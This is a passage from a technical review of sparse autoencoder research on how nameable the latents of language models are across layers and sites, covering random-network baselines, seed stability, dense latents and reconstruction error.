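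### Random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. (An earlier version of their paper had the stronger title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at many depths. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has entries, with 32 active on each token. They compared five versions of each model:

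- The normal trained model.
- The model as it was before training.
- A model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- The same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.
- A control in which the trained model receives a new random embedding each time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

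Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each dictionary and tried to identify the texts or tokens that activate each one. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised models overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. This agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers, where naming scores clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones.

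In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, both fuzzing and detection scores fell in later layers, and the pattern was much the same in the randomised versions as in the trained ones. In Pythia-1B, there was no overall decline. Whether scores fell with depth therefore depended more on the model's size than on whether it had been trained.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the lead of latents over random directions in interpretability shrank with depth in Pythia-70M, but they did not compare the latents with those from a random network. Some of the decline may therefore come from the architecture, text, dictionaries or scoring, which trained and random networks share. This weakens the evidence that late latents represent more complex ideas. Learned complexity could still contribute, since scores in trained and random networks can fall for different reasons.

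Random networks can have nameable latents because text already has a sparse structure. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few meaningful directions, with $D$ holding the directions, $z$ their mostly zero strengths and $\varepsilon$ a little noise. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change, but the strengths $z$ stay the same, so a dictionary may still find them. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random layers can make activations look sparser than they were. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

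Two layers can have similar average scores even if the latents in one mostly fire on single words and those in the other respond to many different tokens. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, a typical latent fires on a single word or fragment, such as "small", "tasks" or "lat", and latents that respond to a wider range of tokens generally score worse. In the trained model, some latents respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions, such as one at layer 8 that fires on phrases about economic development.

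Heap and colleagues checked their results with ten times as much training data in two models and with several dictionary sizes in another. The main limits are that they studied one family of models and only 100 latents per dictionary, which is too few to rule out moderate differences between trained and random networks. They claim only that average naming scores may fail to show anything extra that dictionaries find in a trained model.

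Later tests support that distinction. *SAEBench* (2025) compares dictionaries for the trained Pythia-1B with dictionaries for a random network. The trained network's dictionaries did much better on most tests, including finding a known concept in a few latents and removing a misleading correlation. The random network's dictionaries did better on a test of whether removing latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. That result is hard to interpret because the random network contains less information. A classifier applied directly to its residual stream reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained network.

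### Do training runs agree equally well at every depth?

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different latents if their weights start from different random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent in one dictionary recurs by calculating the fraction of other training runs that produced a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in 5% or fewer.

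Stability separates trained from random networks far better than naming scores do. A large part of the dictionary was stable in the trained GPT-2, but few latents were stable in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though detection scores there could still be high.

Agreement between runs also varies with depth. The table shows the percentage of latents in each group for TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 and 66,000 latents.

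| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16k | Unstable, 66k | Stable, 16k | Stable, 66k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9 | 8.8 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| | 7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| | 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 63.4 |
| | 7 | 6.2 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| | 10 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 58.8 |
| | 12 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
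| | 18 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 50.9 |

With the smaller dictionaries, the fraction of unstable latents falls with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma. With the larger ones, it barely changes with depth in Gemma, and in Pythia it jumps to nearly half at layer 7. Of the three Pythia layers, layer 4 is the least reproducible with small dictionaries but the most reproducible with large ones.

Latent stability could affect the nameable share because unstable latents tend to have worse names. At layer 7 of GPT-2, stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have perfect detection scores. Among latents with reasonably good scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "wr", while a typical stable one fires on a phrase such as "no longer".

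In GPT-2, the fraction of latents that are unstable falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. If stable and intermediate latents were 30 percentage points more likely to be nameable than unstable ones, this fall would raise the nameable share by almost six points. The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B gives about one point, so unstable latents probably have little effect on how its nameable share changes with depth.

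The nameable share could stay about the same from run to run even if the runs agree on few latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, but each run divides that region differently. One run might find a latent for words starting with "wr" where another finds one for words starting with "wh", and people could name both.

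The rate also depends on how strictly researchers compare latents. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and required close agreement in both the encoder and the decoder. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 29% of latents in a dictionary trained on 50 million activations had such a match in the reference dictionary, compared with 2% in a dictionary trained on 5 million. They changed the amount of data as well as the matching rule, so these figures don't contradict the high stability in the table.

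### How much difference chance can make

If a layer's true nameable share is $p$ and researchers score a sample of $n$ latents, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and 300 latents per layer, as in the Gemma 2 9B curve, the margin is 5 percentage points in either direction. With the 45 human ratings per site and layer in *Jumping Ahead*, it is 13 points. The margins for the difference between two layers are about 1.4 times as large as these single-layer margins, or 7 and 19 points.

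Picking out the best and worst layers makes the problem worse, because a study with more layers is more likely to include some with unusual samples. The table shows the expected gap between the highest and lowest results if the true nameable share were 70% in every layer.

| Layers or combinations | Latents in each | Margin for one | Expected gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 300 | ±5 points | 12 points |
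| 5 | 50 | ±13 points | 15 points |
| 9 | 45 | ±13 points | 20 points |

The second row shows the sample sizes of the largest DAFI experiment, in which the last of five layers had the highest pass rate. The third row shows those of the human ratings in *Jumping Ahead*. With samples of either size, one layer can easily look best by chance.

Grouping layers makes the margin of error much smaller. With 300 scored latents per layer, a third of Gemma 2 9B's layers would contain 4,200, which would reduce the margin to 1.4 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain broad trends in a study of that size, but differences in L0 or filtering still could, and scoring more latents would not remove those differences.

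### A fair comparison

A study that wanted to isolate the effect of depth and site could use Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and proceed as follows:

1. Train dictionaries of one kind and one width on the same text at every layer and site, with three values of L0. Train a few of them for longer to check that late layers don't need more data. Compare layers once at equal L0 and once at equal reconstruction error.
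2. Repeat the training with several random seeds at an early, a middle and a late layer, and compare the nameable shares as well as the individual latents.
3. Sample latents from the full range of firing rates, including rare ones, and report how many each layer loses to the filter. Score some of them again with much longer examples.
4. At every layer, score a random dictionary and a dictionary trained on a randomised network.
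5. Use the same describer, scorer and cutoff throughout, and publish the full distribution of scores.

The study would need about 1,300 latents from each of two given layers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. That comes to roughly 100,000 latents across 26 layers and three sites. Fuzzing all of them on 200 snippets each would cost about $1,400 for one value of L0, at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 70B.

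Training would take more resources. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each dictionary. At that rate, the 234 dictionaries in the first step would take about 2,800 GPU hours, not counting repeats with other seeds.

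## Does any layer or site hold most of the computation that has no name?

No study has found one layer or site that holds most of the unnamed computation. Latents without good names and reconstruction error both occur at every depth. In *Jumping Ahead*, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the attention output had the lowest automated scores. These scores make the middle layers and the attention output the obvious places to look, but they describe typical latents, which may contribute little to a layer's computation.

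### Weighting latents by their use

The nameable share counts every live latent once, whether it fires on one token in a million or on every third token. To estimate how much of a layer's activity has a name, researchers can give each latent a weight $w_i$ for how much the model uses it. The use-weighted share is then

$$N^{\text{use}}_{\ell,s}(T, c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A_{\ell,s},\; T(i) \ge c} w_i}{\sum_{i \in A_{\ell,s}} w_i}$$

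The simplest weight is the fraction of tokens on which a latent fires. These fractions add up to L0, so the formula gives the named share of the latents active on an average token.

Latents can also be weighted by their effect. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by how strongly its direction affects the score of the correct next token. The more latents were active at once, the more evenly this effect was spread across them. How often a latent fires therefore probably reflects its importance better in less sparse dictionaries.

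A few very frequent latents can make up a noticeable part of the activity. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, fewer than 0.06% fire on more than 10% of tokens, so there are at most about 79 of them. If each fires on a tenth of tokens, together they supply

$$79 \times 0.1 \approx 8 \text{ active latents per token}$$

At an L0 of 100, this is 8% of the activity. If each fired on 30% of tokens, it would be 24%.

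Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that latents that fire frequently tend to be less interpretable. Suppose people can name none of these latents and 70% of the others, regardless of how often the others fire. The nameable share is still 70%, but the share weighted by how often each latent fires is 64% if the frequent latents fire on 10% of tokens and 53% if they fire on 30%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend reporting scores weighted by frequency alongside the usual averages. In their extreme example, most latents in a dictionary each respond to one pair of adjacent tokens, and a small remainder reconstructs everything else. The dictionary's average score would be excellent, although the latents that do most of the reconstruction might have no names.

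Smith and colleagues tested the idea on dictionaries for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, nearly all kinds of dictionary scored lower as L0 rose. Scores also fell as firing frequency rose at every level of sparsity, so the problem is not confined to the few latents that fire more than 10% of the time. At this layer, the nameable share is probably lower when weighted by use. Smith and colleagues tested only one layer, so it is unknown whether the size of this gap varies with depth.

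They also changed the training penalty to discourage frequent latents, which tended to raise the weighted scores but made reconstruction slightly worse. They warn that the new penalty may just split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. That would leave the use-weighted share about the same, because the rarer latents would together fire on the same tokens. The higher weighted scores therefore suggest that some of the rarer latents were easier to describe.

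### What the most frequent latents do

Many latents that fire often have a recognisable function even though the text that activates them looks meaningless. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers first checked whether dense latents come from the training method. At layer 25, the last layer, they removed from the activations the directions that the dense latents span, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

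Most very frequent latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents a single quantity, with one latent for high values and the other for low ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, adds that training the dictionary from different random starting weights changes the individual latents but not the space they span. Someone who names these latents one at a time may therefore be describing arbitrary parts of something that would be easier to name as a whole.

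The kinds of dense latent change with depth:

| Depth | Kind | What the latents do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Position | follow the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph |
| Early | Meaningful word | separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in" |
| Middle | Context-binding | follow the current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Last | Alphabet | raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a given letter |
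| Last | Nullspace | affect how confident the model's prediction is |

(Latents for the position within the whole text occur at every depth.)

Some of these names fit loosely. Sun and colleagues count a latent as a position latent if its rank correlation with the distance is above 0.4 in either direction, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The meaningful-word rule fits better, and for many early dense latents it predicts firing with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5).

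The context-binding latents matter most for this question because they may have no fixed name. One pair at layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues turned up one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, all between layers 12 and 17, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The latents affect what the model writes, but a description that works in one text mostly fails in the next. Sun and colleagues think the latents may mark whichever idea is currently active, though they can't rule out a general property that nobody has recognised.

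Nullspace latents are also hard to name, because they lie in directions that have little direct effect on the choice of the next token, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk. The usual names, based on a latent's inputs or outputs, would both fail. Yet removing some of these latents changes the spread of the model's predicted probabilities far more than removing random latents does. "Adjusts the model's confidence" is a reasonable name for them, but none of the common scoring methods would find it.

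Layer 25 has about 105 dense latents, at least 10 of which are active per token. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. The proportion of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues could explain many of the dense latents in those two layers, so the rise doesn't show that most of the unnamed computation is there. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

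### Latents that matter for a task are easier to name

Weighting by importance can have the opposite effect to weighting by frequency. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated how much Pythia-70M's output would change if each latent took a different value, then chose the 30 latents with the largest effects on each of two tasks. In one task, the model has to choose a verb form that matches the subject, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". In the other, a classifier built on the model classifies short biographies as those of professors or nurses.

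People rated how interpretable the latents were on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated neurons chosen in the same ways:

| Chosen for | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Scores for the neurons, which serve as a control, hardly changed. They should have risen too if raters simply found important units easier to interpret. So the latents with the largest effects in these tasks seem easier to name than typical ones, and the nameable share could be higher if each latent were weighted by its effect on the output.

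The choice of tasks limits how far this result generalises. Many of the latents behind the profession classifier detect easily recognised things, such as gendered pronouns, names, or words about nursing and academia. Grammatical patterns are less obvious, and the ratings for them were lower. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a topic, such as politics, when the pattern was grammatical, such as plural nouns. The important latents could be much harder to name for a task that nobody knows how to describe. The raters were also machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety. The study does not break the ratings down by layer or site.

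### How much of the computation do the names carry?

A latent can pass a naming test even though its name is too vague to replace it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this directly by running part of a model from the descriptions alone:

1. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32 latents active on each token.
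2. They wrote a one-sentence description of each latent using the usual procedure.
3. Llama 3 8B read each description and a piece of text, and predicted how strongly the latent should fire on the last token.
4. They put these predictions in place of the real activations and measured how well the model still predicted text.

Replacing every latent made the model do about as badly as it did when the transcoder's latents contributed nothing. The same test on a residual-stream SAE gave a similar result.

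Paulo and Belrose attribute this mainly to false alarms. If a scorer correctly rejects a fraction $q$ of the tokens on which a latent is silent, the expected number of latents that it wrongly turns on is

$$(1 - q)(32{,}768 - 32)$$

With $q = 0.99$, that is about 327 latents, ten times the number that should be active. The actual $q$ was around 0.8, which gives about 6,500. Even if the descriptions predicted every true activation, only about one predicted activation in 200 would be correct. The same descriptions could score quite well in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

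To reduce the false activations, Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each latent fired about as often and as strongly as it really does. This removed many false activations but also many true ones. Replacing the latents that had the best detection scores did less damage than replacing random latents, so the scores do measure something useful.

An earlier test was more encouraging. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) simulated latents in GPT-2 Small using descriptions written as token patterns, which a program can apply without a language model. The simulated latents captured more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens alone would, and larger and sparser dictionaries did better. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, and a stronger language model than Llama 3 8B might also predict activations far better. For now, even a use-weighted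 share of 100% would not mean that the descriptions could replace a layer.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Reconstruction error has no latents, so neither share includes it. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer and site of Pythia-70M and reported how much each one missed. The table summarises the six layers. The rise in loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when it receives the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. The last column compares this with the rise from deleting the activation.

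| Site | Variance missed | Average rise in loss | Average rise as a share of the rise from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.03 | 5.5% |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.11 | 6.2% |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.48 | 5.3% |

The attention dictionaries miss the most variance on average, but their errors affect predictions the least. Relative to what each site contributes, all three sites lose about the same. The loss rises most for the residual stream because everything the model has computed so far passes through it. In Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement circuits, removing the residual stream's error terms also did more damage than removing those of the MLPs and attention blocks.

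The residual stream shows no clear trend with depth. The dictionaries at layers 2 and 3 miss only 4% of the variance, less than at any other layer, yet their reconstructions cause some of the largest rises in loss (0.55 and 0.58). The size of an error therefore does not reliably indicate how much computation it contains. These dictionaries also differ in L0, and more recent methods reconstruct activations better.

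Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the error consists of, mainly in the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They split it into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n(x)$$

$B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, so $Bx$ is the linear part and $n(x)$ is the remainder. The linear part accounts for 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary. It shrinks as dictionaries get wider, which suggests that it contains many directions that a larger dictionary would learn. When L0 is fixed, the nonlinear part stays about the same size as dictionaries get wider, both at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A better method of choosing which latents to activate also hardly reduced it.

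Engels and colleagues also measured how well the activation predicts the size of the error. With L0 near 50, the fraction of variance explained is low in the first few layers, rises quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, dips slightly in the mid-to-late layers and falls steeply in the last few. They argue that the size should be predictable when the error is mostly a sum of ordinary directions that the dictionary has not learned. On this reading, people could still name much of the error in the middle of the network. The low values at both ends are harder to interpret. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicts the size of the error better than the activation does, so the error there is not random.

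One test of whether people could name what a dictionary misses used new SAEs trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts are about equal in size. The new SAEs reconstructed 46% of the variance of the linear part and 41% of the variance of the nonlinear part. Descriptions of the latents for the linear part were about five percentage points more accurate than those for the nonlinear part. So a second dictionary could capture a little under half of this error, and people can describe some of the latents even for the nonlinear part.

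Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part is not just noise that has no effect on them.

Later work shows that some of the error depends on what the dictionary has to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 models on medical text alone. These explained up to 20% more variance than conventional SAEs, which spread the same number of latents across all subjects. The result doesn't show how much of the error would remain if a dictionary covered every subject as well as these cover medical text.

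### Where most of the unnamed computation could be

Besides their low score in *Jumping Ahead*, two findings suggest that the middle layers may hold most of the unnamed computation. Context-binding latents are most common there, and if their meaning changes from text to text, a better describer won't find a fixed name for them. Wider dictionaries also do little to reduce the nonlinear error at the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, while at the other layers they checked it shrinks somewhat. However, Gemma Scope has more dictionary sizes for those two layers, so the difference may come from better data. The latents that Sun and colleagues identified as context-binding are also few, and the median naming scores in Gemma 2 9B are about level after the first few layers. Dictionaries of many widths at every layer would show whether the error that remains as dictionaries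 widen is really larger in the middle. Researchers would also need use-weighted shares for each layer, with a test that lets a latent's name depend on the text.

The case for attention outputs is weaker. Their latents scored lowest in *Jumping Ahead*, and in Pythia-70M their dictionaries miss the most variance. In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B dictionaries, replacing the attention output with its reconstruction generally hurt predictions more than doing so at the other two sites. In Pythia-70M it hurt least. If the rises in loss added up over the six layers, attention errors would raise the loss by 0.16 and MLP errors by 0.68. The results may conflict because the models differ or because the dictionaries differ in sparsity, since the Pythia attention dictionaries had up to 215 latents active at once. Human raters found no significant difference between the sites, and attention latents are especially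 hard to name when the describer cannot see the earlier tokens that contributed to them. A fair test would show the describer those tokens, weight each latent by its effect on the output and use dictionaries with equal L0 at all three sites. If attention still had the lowest share of latents that people can name, the cause would more likely be what attention computes.

Reconstruction error is the most certain candidate, because it has no names at any cutoff. But its share of the variance is fairly small in Pythia-70M, and a larger or more specialised dictionary could make part of it nameable. Whether the error outweighs the unnamed latents depends on the cutoff. Suppose a dictionary misses 10% of the variance and the use-weighted share of named latents is 60%, with each latent weighted by its part in the reconstruction. As a rough estimate that treats variance as a measure of computation,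 named latents then cover 54%, unnamed latents 36% and the error 10%. If a looser cutoff raises the use-weighted share to 90%, unnamed latents cover only 9%, slightly less than the error.

Researchers could compare the unnamed latents with the error directly by running a model with only the named latents, then adding the unnamed latents and the error separately to see which restores more of its performance. They could repeat this at every layer and site. They would have to choose the tasks carefully, because Marks and colleagues' ratings suggest that familiar tasks depend on latents that are unusually easy to name.

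Finally, the unnamed computation may be spread across every layer. Some interpretability researchers have suggested in informal posts that models build many concepts gradually over several layers. A dictionary at any one layer would then contain latents for intermediate steps that have no natural description. Much of the unnamed computation would consist of these steps, and better descriptions of single layers would do little to help people name it.

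The direct evidence that each MLP mostly adds a fragment of a concept comes from a toy network made only of MLP layers, which learned a fixed answer for each pair of inputs. Its error fell steadily from layer to layer, but individual answers became correct only near the end, and no single layer was decisive for them. However, the network had to memorise arbitrary answers, whereas a language model can build concepts out of simpler ones that already have names. Transcoder results also count somewhat against the idea. If it were right, a transcoder's latents should be especially hard to name, but they have better names than SAE latents for the same MLP.

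Still, half-formed latents could explain part of the error. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the dictionary reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, and could explain only about 6–10% of it. So most of what the layer-20 dictionary misses is not simply content that the earlier dictionaries had captured. We would expect this result if concepts stay unfinished over several layers, but also if all the dictionaries share the same weakness.

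A better test would train one dictionary on several neighbouring layers at once, so that a single latent could represent a concept across the layers where the model builds it. If its latents were much easier to name than those of single-layer dictionaries with the same size, L0 and reconstruction error, half-formed latents would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers could also track a concept with a known value, such as a city's latitude, from layer to layer and check whether the latents that carry it become easier to describe as the model's estimate improves.
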